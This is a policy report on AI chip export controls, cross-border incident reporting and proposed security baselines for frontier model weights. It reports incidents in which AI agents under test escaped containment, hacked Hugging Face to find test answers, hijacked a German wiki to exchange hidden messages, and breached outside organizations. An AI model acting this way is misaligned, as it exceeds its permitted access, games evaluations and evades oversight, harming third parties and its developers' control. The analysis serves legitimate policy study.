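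The 2026 rule addresses part of that complaint, because its worldwide control applies only above a certain amount of compute and only to certain customers. But non-US buyers in the five named countries need a license even if they serve no Chinese customers. A Chinese chip could appeal to them if it is available sooner.

How many would switch depends on whether China has chips to spare. China has only about 10% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, so it would probably have few chips to export in the near term. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in China and some other countries to have advanced chips made abroad. This should slow the growth of an alternative supply, but it gives China more reason to build its own factories.

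Another objection is that the rule burdens friendly countries. Thailand is a US treaty ally, and Singapore helped investigate Megaspeed. Their companies now face paperwork and delays that US companies in the same cities can avoid, which gives the US companies a commercial advantage. Governments that see the rule as protection for US business may be less willing to help enforce it.

The choice of countries also looks partly political. In July the United States relaxed licensing for the UAE, a large investor, and four months later it imposed a new license requirement on Singapore and Brazil. The evidence of diversion is better for Malaysia, where trade records are consistent with smuggling. But the five countries are not necessarily those with the greatest risk.

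The way the government wrote the rule adds to this suspicion. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, although BIS must administer it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they knew of no earlier rule that BIS had issued but not written. Political choices can still be sensible security policy, but a host country that expects to negotiate its removal from the list has less reason to improve its oversight.

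China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Southeast Asian countries could then face U.S. penalties if they tolerate evasion and Chinese pressure if they do not, which would give them reason to cooperate with both governments as little as possible.

### Customer checks without a security standard

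BIS's summary of the rule and its list of the main changes cover who may use the chips, where the chips may go and which companies must check their customers. Neither includes a requirement for data centers to guard against intruders, and neither covers encryption, guards, staff vetting or the reporting of break-ins. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes includes no such requirements either, though it includes the removal of an unenforced export control on model weights.

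A data center in Kuala Lumpur could therefore comply with the rule by refusing Chinese customers, even if it kept a US developer's weights on badly protected servers, while a very secure data center would break the rule by renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company without a license. The worldwide control applies only to customers based in the listed countries, so it doesn't require providers to check whether customers based elsewhere are running stolen models.

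BIS could still use licenses to improve security, since it can attach conditions to them, as it did for G42 and Humain in 2025. It could, for example, require a Malaysian applicant to let outside experts test its defenses. But US-headquartered companies in the five countries don't need a license, so such conditions would not apply to the large US cloud providers, whose data centers are the most likely to hold American developers' weights.

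## Incident reporting when countries' duties differ

US export controls do not require a data center to report a break-in. Any duty to report the theft of a model's weights comes from other laws, which differ in what a company must report, how soon and to whom. A warning filed in one country can help developers in another, so a country without a reporting duty should do less damage than one with badly guarded data centers. But some current rules, including those of California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, cover the theft of weights only if someone gets hurt.

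### Breaches, AI incidents and software flaws

Governments ask for three kinds of report. Breach reports cover intrusions into computer systems. AI incident reports cover cases where a model has caused serious harm or escaped its developer's control, even if no outsider took part. Flaw reports cover weaknesses in software, whether or not anyone has exploited them.

One event can lead to three kinds of report. In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face had a breach to report. OpenAI had an AI incident to report, and it also had flaws to report to the maker of the software that had failed to contain the models.

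Theft of model weights is clearly a breach but less clearly an AI incident, because the model does nothing when a thief copies it, and any harm may come months later.

### What companies must report, and when

The table compares the main duties to report breaches and AI incidents as of December 2026. The last column shows whether a company would have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody suffered physical harm.

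| Rule | Who reports to whom | First deadline | Theft of weights without physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 | Cloud and data center companies to a national authority | 24 hours, with more detail within 72 hours and a final report a month later | Probably yes |
| EU: AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Unclear |
| EU: Code of Practice | Developers that signed it, to the AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes |
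| California: SB 53 | Frontier developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York: RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers to a new state office | 72 hours | Probably not |
| US: critical infrastructure law of 2022 | Covered companies to the cybersecurity agency CISA | 72 hours, once CISA's final rule is in effect | Only if the rule covers the company |
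| US: securities rules | Listed companies to the public | 4 business days after judging an incident material | Only if it matters to investors |
| UK: 2018 regulations | Cloud providers to the data protection regulator | 72 hours | Probably not, unless it disrupts the service |
| China: 2025 incident rules | Network operators to the authorities | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Yes, if the loss or the threat to national security is large enough |
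| India: 2022 directions | Companies and data centers to the national response team, CERT-In | 6 hours | Yes |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, counts unauthorized access to model weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer could have its best model stolen and not have to report the theft to the state until someone was hurt. Even then, the developer would have to find out that the injury came from the stolen copy, which it has no way to monitor.

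New York's legislature first passed a broader definition of a reportable incident, which included theft of model weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 brought the law close to California's. The two laws now differ mainly in how quickly incidents must be reported, and a shorter deadline doesn't help if the theft isn't reportable.

The EU's AI Act is vaguer about what counts as a "serious" incident. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists the harms that qualify: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. The firm notes that the act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. Copying a file does not fit easily into any of these categories. Harm to property comes closest, but the developer still has the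 original.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the act, fills this gap by treating the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. After the first report, a signatory must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). But the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. A developer that hasn't signed could argue that the act itself doesn't cover a theft that has harmed nobody.

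NIS2 covers the same event from the operator's side. Under a 2024 EU regulation, an incident at a cloud provider is significant if a suspected malicious act compromises the confidentiality of data in its service. The theft of model weights should meet that test even if the thief never runs the model.

India and China have the reporting duties that most clearly cover a theft from a data center, and the shortest deadlines. India's list of reportable incidents includes unauthorized access to data and attacks on AI systems. China's rules cover incidents that cause direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000), far less than the value of a frontier model. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI.

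A report due within a few hours may not contain much information, because six hours after noticing an intruder, a company often doesn't know what the intruder took. The EU's staged reports deal with this better, because the first warning can be brief.

The UK plans a similar approach. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, and would extend reporting to data centers. It would not create a separate duty to report AI incidents.

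### A theft from a data center in Malaysia

Suppose a US cloud company runs a data center in Malaysia that serves a model for a California developer. The developer also sells the model in the EU. On Monday at 9 a.m., the cloud company's security team confirms that an intruder has copied the model's weights. The intruder took no personal data, and nobody has suffered physical harm. The developer has signed the EU's code, and Malaysia has not designated the data center's operator as critical infrastructure.

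| Report | Deadline | Required in this case? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company to the developer | Set by their contract | If the contract requires it |
| Cloud company to Malaysia's National Cyber Security Agency | 6 hours for first details, 14 days for the rest | No, because Malaysia has not designated the operator |
| Cloud company to Malaysia's data protection commissioner | 72 hours | No, because the intruder took no personal data |
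| Cloud company to an EU authority under NIS2 | 24 hours | Doubtful, unless the breach also affects its services in the EU |
| Developer to the EU's AI Office | 5 days after learning of the theft | Yes, under the code |
| Developer to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No |
| Either company to CISA | 72 hours | Only if the final rule is in effect and covers it |
| Either company to its investors | 4 business days after judging the theft material | Only if it is listed and the theft is material |

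If the contract gives the cloud company three days, the developer may not hear about the theft until Thursday. The developer then has five days to report it, so the AI Office might not receive a report until the following Tuesday, eight days after the discovery. By then the thief could have copied the file to other countries.

The AI Office in Brussels is the only authority certain to be entitled to a report. The Malaysian police, who could search the building and question the staff, might never hear of the theft. California's emergency office might not hear of it either, and nor might the authorities in Britain and India, where someone could use the stolen model to attack hospitals and banks. The companies could tell any of these authorities voluntarily, and would probably call the FBI, but they might also decide to tell as few people as possible.

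If Malaysia had designated the operator, the country's cybersecurity agency would have heard about the incident by Monday afternoon. The host country's law can greatly affect how quickly local authorities can act. But the EU's claim doesn't depend on Malaysian law, because it attaches to the developer and the market where the developer sells.

That claim has limits too. The AI Act might not apply if the stolen model were unreleased and the developer was only testing it, even though a thief would gain most from such a model. And if the intruder were the Malaysian government, using a secret order that forbade local staff to tell anyone, the developer's five-day reporting period would never begin because the developer would not know about the intrusion.

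### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion shows how detection and reporting worked in a real case. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees AI agents under training reach the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
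| July 5–6 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service, shuts it down and reports a flaw to the maker |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
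| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence and find the connection |
| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

The agents were looking for the answers to their test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had just launched.

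Hugging Face detected the intrusion before the company responsible knew of it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that Hugging Face had told law enforcement, but it could not identify the model. Hugging Face's chief executive later said the company had suspected a frontier developer because the agent was so sophisticated (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

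Direct contact between the companies established that OpenAI's models were behind the breach. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had left behind and called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced the finding the next day, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

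A legal deadline would probably not have sped this up. The OpenAI leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the earlier warnings, so they had no incident to report. OpenAI acknowledges that some of those warnings could have triggered an earlier response. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) emphasizes that staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert. A duty to report near misses might have made someone senior look at the May and June events together, but it might also have overwhelmed the regulator with harmless alerts.

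The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, said after the disclosure that almost everything known about the incident came from OpenAI, the company responsible. OpenAI has since brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior, and a security firm to check its main findings.

The intrusion had little to do with differences between countries. Both companies are American. Sherman (2026) writes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that the United States is well behind many other countries in regulating cybersecurity and AI. California's law probably did not require a report, since nobody was injured, although one could argue that its clause on models that deceive their developers to get around controls did. OpenAI still reported the incident to a regulator, the AI Office in Brussels.

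### What counts as serious enough to report

Whether the AI Act required that report is disputed. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it did, but that future incidents may fall outside the act. OpenAI's later incidents show how uncertain the reporting threshold is.

In September, researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to exchange messages in about 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks before saying anything publicly.

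Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the wiki case met the legal test, because nobody was hurt and no infrastructure stopped working. Hennis suggests that the code may have made reporting easier, since signatories recognize that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under the code, developers are to consider near misses when they reassess their risks, but they do not have to report near misses.

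Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published later in September, contradicts this account, saying that OpenAI did not report the wiki case. It adds that the company filed no formal report on another incident in which, according to independent researchers, its agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software library. OpenAI said the agents had used the library for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit flaws. The Commission has not published the reports, so outsiders cannot check which account of the wiki case is correct.

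Independent researchers, rather than OpenAI or a regulator, brought both incidents to public attention. Even a strict law has this weakness if it relies on the responsible company to come forward.

### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

The EU's reporting duties already applied in July 2026, but the Commission could not investigate or fine AI developers until August 2, as Tech Policy Press explains. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The Anthropic case concerns a Claude model that gained access to three outside organizations during testing.

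Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had breached any organizations based in the EU. It has publicly confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies.

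The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European think tank cep, argues that this leaves no clear duty to report what an unreleased model does during an internal test.

The Commission has several possible replies. OpenAI had duties for at least one of the models involved, because GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in Europe. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a model's life as starting with its main training run and counts later versions built from that run as the same model. If the research model shared a run with a released one, the Commission could argue that the act covered both. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

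The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The argument that this term describes models that reached the internet is the weaker one, because the act uses it for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI meant to keep its models contained.

The Commission therefore has a fairly strong case for GPT-5.6 Sol and an uncertain one for the research model. An incident that involved only an unreleased model would be harder still to bring under the act, and the same doubt applies to the theft of such a model's weights.

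### When a report helps an attacker

An incident report describes how an attacker got in, often before the company has fixed the weakness. This makes the report useful to the next attacker, and more so if many governments receive it.

China's 2021 rule on software flaws has caused the most concern. It sets a 48-hour deadline for reporting a flaw to the industry ministry, even if nobody has exploited it. The rule also restricts publication before a fix is available and forbids people to share information about undisclosed flaws with foreign organizations other than the product's maker.

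The ministry takes the rule seriously. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that companies around the world use, and told the volunteers who maintain it. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not also told the government promptly.

The ministry shares such reports with China's national emergency response team, according to *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. The study found that the team's partners include a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. In 2022, Microsoft reported that Chinese state hackers were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws, and thought the new rule was a likely reason.

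This evidence shows that intelligence officers can see the reports, and the timing is consistent with reported flaws being used in attacks. It does not show that attackers got any particular flaw from a company's report, which outsiders could rarely establish. China presents the rule as a way to get flaws fixed quickly and stop people from publishing them too early. Its foreign ministry says China opposes all hacking and accuses the United States of being the worst offender.

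Other governments keep flaws secret too. The US National Security Agency held on to a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years, until someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting it and published the tool in 2017. Criminals and North Korean hackers then used it against hospitals and companies around the world. But the agency found that flaw itself, whereas China's rule makes companies report theirs to the government.

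Since September 2026, the EU has also required makers of digital products to report flaws to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, but only if a malicious actor is already exploiting them. Dozens of security experts objected to the draft law, arguing that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract spies. The final version lets authorities delay passing on a report if sharing it would be dangerous. The United States, the UK and India have no comparable general duty.

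Harmonized deadlines would not solve this problem and could make it worse. Suppose a cloud company serves 30 countries, and each government has a 2% chance of leaking any report it receives or using it for its own hacking. If all 30 receive the same report, the chance that at least one leaks or exploits it is about 45% (1 − 0.98³⁰). The 2% is invented, but the calculation shows that keeping a shared report secret is a weakest-link problem, even though the information in it is more useful the more widely it is shared.

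Hackers can also steal reports from a well-meaning government. In January 2024, intruders got into a CISA system that held security plans for US chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had taken any data, but an attacker who had the plans would have known where each plant was vulnerable.

Companies have started to limit what they share. After a suspected leak in 2025, Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to security partners in countries, including China, that make companies report flaws to the government, according to Bloomberg. Chinese defenders now get less warning of attacks on Microsoft's products, including any by criminals.

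When model weights are stolen, much of the urgent information is less risky to share. Other governments can prepare for misuse if they know which model the thief has and what it can do, without knowing which security weaknesses remain. But none of the breach rules in the first table separates these two kinds of information by recipient, so a company that wants to warn widely has to write different reports for different recipients itself.

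### How reports cross borders

Inside the EU, an authority that receives a NIS2 report has to inform any other member states affected by the incident. No equivalent rule covers the rest of the world. National response teams exchange warnings through FIRST, an association of hundreds of teams, but voluntarily and mostly with teams they trust. The Frontier Model Forum's members, most of them American, agreed in 2025 to tell one another about threats and flaws, but the agreement covers only some competitors and no governments.

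The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, published a common reporting framework in 2025 to make AI incident reports comparable. It lists 29 facts that a report could include, such as what happened, when, and how severe the harm was. Seven are mandatory for anyone who uses the framework. The European Commission has said it wants its own rules on serious incidents to align with it. If they do, a regulator in Japan that received a European report could read it without having to work out what each term means.

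However, the framework does not oblige anyone to send it. The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the monitor's entry on the July case, is dated the day OpenAI disclosed it and classifies the event as an incident because the models' malfunction led directly to the attack. Because the monitor relies on news stories, it can help researchers count and compare known cases, but it can't warn anyone about a theft the victim has kept quiet.

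### One silent country

When a country has no reporting duty, the system usually loses some warnings but still works. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that attackers use the same method in five countries, and that each country has an independent 50% chance that the victim notices and sends a warning that reaches everyone. The chance of at least one warning is about 97%. If one country requires no reports and its companies send none, the chance falls only to 94%. If three countries send no reports, it is still 75%.

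A theft of model weights in the country that does not report incidents is the exception. The chance of a warning about it falls from 50% to zero, because reports of other thefts do not reveal this one.

Duties on developers can cover part of this gap, as in the Malaysian example, where the AI Office is entitled to a report. These duties work only if the operator tells the developer about the theft, the developer is free to disclose it, and the law that applies to the developer counts it as an incident. A developer that signed the code must report the theft of a model on sale in the EU. If the model is unreleased and held in the United States, California's law requires a report only if someone dies or is injured, federal law may not require one either, and it is unclear whether the EU is entitled to one. The largest gap in reporting is therefore probably in the United States, where most frontier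 models are trained, rather than in a country with a small data center industry.

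## Proposals for a minimum security baseline

To get model weights better protected in another country, where its own police have no authority, a government can put conditions on something the data centers need, such as chips, models or customers, or persuade the host government to act. Either approach could support a security baseline, a minimum set of protections that every covered site or company must meet. Proposals for a baseline take five forms, which differ most in how much they depend on the host country.

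| Approach | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What happens on failure | Does it work without the host country's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License conditions | The exporting government, so far the United States | Outside assessors and export officials | Loss of chips, licenses or approved status | Mostly, though inspectors have to be able to enter |
| Home-country duties | The developer's own government | That government's regulators, through the developer | Penalties for the developer | Yes, except against the host government itself |
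| Market-access rules | A large market, such as the EU | That market's regulator | Fines or exclusion from the market | Yes, with the same exception |
| Certification of countries | An international body | That body's auditors | Other countries restrict trade with the host | No, but refusing an audit has a cost |
| Treaty or political agreement | The countries that sign | Whoever they appoint, if anyone | Usually diplomatic pressure | No |

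### License conditions and the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came closest to a worldwide baseline in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country and added the weights of the most capable closed models to the list of controlled exports, as category 4E091.

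The category covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that the total included later fine-tuning but not collecting training data. Open-weight models were exempt. So were closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, as the UK's AI Security Institute found for hacking ability, a closed model would have left the category about that long after its release. By then, a thief would have much less to gain from stealing it.

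Exporting these weights needed a license, which officials would normally refuse to any company based outside the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and the UK. The rule extended even to weights that a foreign company had trained abroad, if it used chips subject to US export law. Companies from the United States and its partners could keep the weights in most other countries without a license, but only at sites that met a long list of conditions. The main ones were:

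- the security controls that US agencies require for their most sensitive unclassified cloud data, with nine additions
- a yearly certificate from an outside assessor with US accreditation
- no windows around the servers, and a constant guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response
- measures against tampering and against the seizure of chips
- storage of weights on machines that no other organization uses
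- a limit on outgoing data for every connection through which someone could reach the weights
- staff screening and a program against insider threats.

In RAND's terms this was roughly SL3, plus a version of the limits on outgoing data that RAND adds at SL4. Any connection fast enough to leak the whole file within six months had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a file assumed to be 2 terabytes, this rule would have covered any connection faster than about 127 kilobytes per second, which is enough to send text to about 630 customers at 200 characters per second each. Almost every commercial service would have needed such an interface.

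An operator that broke the conditions could lose its approved status, and therefore its supply of chips, in one country or everywhere. A US company such as Microsoft could apply without involving the host government. An Emirati or Malaysian operator could get approval only if its government had an arrangement with the US government, and even then the operator could not hold the controlled weights at a site it both owned and ran.

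The UAE shows the difference this would have made. The 35,000 Blackwell chips that the United States approved for G42 in November 2025 have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 1.4 billion. The Diffusion Rule would have let an approved national operator install almost 1.6 billion TPP by the end of 2025. If G42 had qualified, it could have had as many chips, but it would have had to meet published conditions and undergo yearly outside checks, and it could not have kept closed frontier weights on machines it ran itself.

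The rule also gave other countries reason to suspect that the standard served American suppliers. Approved operators had to stop depending on advanced chips and network equipment from China. US companies with worldwide approval had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. In most countries, buyers without approved status shared a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The United States could at most double a country's cap in return for assurances from its government.

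These quotas did not help protect files. A future rule could keep the security conditions and drop the quotas, so that a data center in Nairobi could qualify on the same terms as one in Dublin. It could also accept assessors from other countries. The fixed costs of compliance would still give large cloud companies an advantage, and that is harder to avoid.

No company ever had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, that it would not enforce them. Morrison Foerster notes protests from industry and US allies. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the decision. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concludes that the blanket refusal to enforce was itself a rule that the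 department had to submit to Congress, and that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

The security conditions, due from January 15, 2026, therefore remained in the regulations for ten months while officials had orders to ignore them. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including Category 4E091, in the same document that restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips. Because the conditions were never applied, nobody knows whether they would have stopped thefts or how host governments would have treated the assessors.

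### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

US export law can apply to a model even when the law has no category for model weights. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it now needs a license for a particular item. The letter covered Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and applied to all foreign persons worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that a US company had warned officials of a way around the models' safeguards.

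Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for all customers (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Two weeks later the department exempted some "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5, and then withdrew the whole order in a letter dated June 30 (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the change to BIS's evaluation of the models' current diversion risks (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

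The order governed who could use the models and applied the same rules to customers in Stockholm and Shenzhen. It did not address how well data centers protected their copies. But the department could use the same kind of letter to require a license before a developer copies a named model's weights to a site abroad. It could grant the license only if the site passes an inspection.

Such a letter would probably have a better legal basis than the June order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a customer's prompt counts as an export, because the customer never sees the weights, but says that access to the weights themselves is probably covered. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has challenged the June order in court. The department based the order partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and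 Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use that rule to require licenses worldwide.

The essay also says that the department could not easily have used the Diffusion Rule's category for weights because it had rescinded that rule. According to GAO, the category was still law in June, though invoking a rule that the department had told its staff not to enforce would have been awkward.

A private letter is quick and needs neither the host country's consent nor a public consultation. These features also make it a poor baseline, because other developers do not know what standard they have to meet and foreign customers can lose a service overnight. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical criteria under an existing temporary category for newly controlled items. The criteria would be the same for every developer and could include security conditions.

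### Duties that follow the developer abroad

A law in the developer's home country binds the developer, which then passes the duty on to foreign data centers by contract. If a site in Malaysia doesn't meet the duty, the developer pays the penalty or moves its model weights.

California's SB 53 already works this way, though it sets no minimum standard and its penalties are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The law covers "unreleased" weights, which probably means weights the developer has not published. That would include the copies of Fable 5 in foreign cloud regions. If a court took the term to mean models that are not yet on sale, the law would not protect those copies.

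In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for a stricter national law modeled on aviation safety. The law would require developers of advanced models to meet strong security standards for their weights, test their security with regular simulated attacks, and work with the government against major attackers. Amodei leaves open how strong the standards should be. A framework that Anthropic (2026) published that month would also require developers to use external evaluators and to keep disclosing risks and incidents.

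In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Weight security is not one of the five, though it could fall under auditing. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. With the same access as employees, they could find out where a company keeps copies of its weights and whether its foreign sites follow its rules, which an outside regulator would struggle to learn.

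Opponents of any legal minimum worry that it will become a maximum, because a company that has met the requirement can justify spending no more. RAND's compliance study reports a similar complaint about box-checking. The seriousness of this problem depends on where the minimum is set. The reviews reported in December put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so a minimum of SL2 could give them an excuse to stop improving their security, while a minimum of SL3 that rose to SL4 for the most dangerous models would require more than they do now. The law could also refer to a standard that experts keep revising, as the SL5 Task Force is doing with its draft, so that outdated measures do not stay in force for a decade.

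A home-country duty is weakest against the host government, because local staff will probably obey its secrecy orders rather than the developer's contract. The home country can deal with this only by forbidding developers to keep certain models in places where the state can compel access. Such a strict rule would hurt developers that have already committed to large foreign sites.

### Rules for entering a market

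The EU can require better security because developers want to sell there. The AI Act's cybersecurity duty is vague, but companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice must set a security goal and say which attackers they intend to stop. These must include outsiders without state backing and disloyal insiders, which makes the requirement close to SL3.

The code's measures include encrypting stored weights, protecting them while chips are using them, and keeping an internal register of every device and location that holds a copy. A company may use other measures that achieve the same result, which makes it harder for one supplier to benefit from the standard. Like the Diffusion Rule, the code exempts models less capable than one that anyone can download.

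The register could be especially useful, because the EU's AI Office could ask to see it, while the public has no such list.

But the AI Office supervises companies, mostly through their documents, and has no right to enter a building in Abu Dhabi, so it depends on what the developer knows about the site. A developer could also launch a model elsewhere first and reach Europe months later, in which case the duty might not apply during the weeks when the weights are most valuable. This method works only for markets that are too important for companies to give up, which excludes most host countries.

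### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries instead of companies. An international organization would set standards for civilian AI and audit whether each government enforces them. Member states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries at any stage of production, and could stop exporting AI chips to those countries.

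This approach would give a host government a reason to inspect every data center on its territory, including those run by small local operators that have no contract with a frontier developer. Aviation and finance already have similar systems, which provide evidence on whether poor ratings change what governments do.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited national aviation regulators since 1999. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own reviews, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add flights to the United States. ICAO publicly flagged serious problems in Thailand in June 2015, and the FAA downgraded the country that December. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO removed its flag in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the top rating until April 2025. India regained its top rating after 15 months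 and Mexico after 28.

Governments will evidently reorganize a regulator when access to American passengers depends on it. It is harder to show that flying became safer as a result, because accidents were already rare.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than unlisted ones. Banks and investors supply much of the pressure. Kida and Paetzold's IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) estimated that being on the "gray list" reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The UAE was on that list from March 2022 to February 2024 and tightened its supervision to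 get off it.

Countries improved their laws more than their practice. The FATF's own 2022 review found that about half of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws for identifying who really owns a company, but only 9% applied them effectively. A list for AI security could likewise leave every host country with new statutes but few inspectors who have ever tested a data center.

The pressure could still be strong, because the Gulf states and Malaysia have invested heavily in AI. But neither aviation audits nor the FATF requires a government to restrain its own intelligence service, and the FATF mostly wants authorities to have more access to private records. These precedents therefore offer no evidence that outside pressure can fix what worries developers most about UAE law, which is how weakly it restrains the intelligence service.

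Country lists also tend to spare powerful countries. In 2016 the FATF rated the United States non-compliant on company ownership but never put it on the gray list, while South Africa spent more than two and a half years there. An honest AI certifier would face the same problem immediately, because US federal law still lacks a general security duty. Poorer countries would need money and trained inspectors to pass. It would be fairer to let a well-protected site in an uncertified country qualify on its own.

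### Treaties and the problem of verification

Countries could also agree on a baseline directly. Each would want to know whether the others were complying, but security is unusually hard to observe from outside. Inspectors can detect missing nuclear material by weighing what remains and comparing the result with the records, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so a similar check would not reveal theft.

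*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests confining the weights of covered models to a few known data centers, which would make inspection more practical. Suppose 30 declared sites hold a covered model and 3 of them fail the baseline. Inspectors who visit 10 sites at random have about a 72% chance of finding at least one of the three. But they would miss an undeclared copy at a 31st site, which might be a single rack in an ordinary office building.

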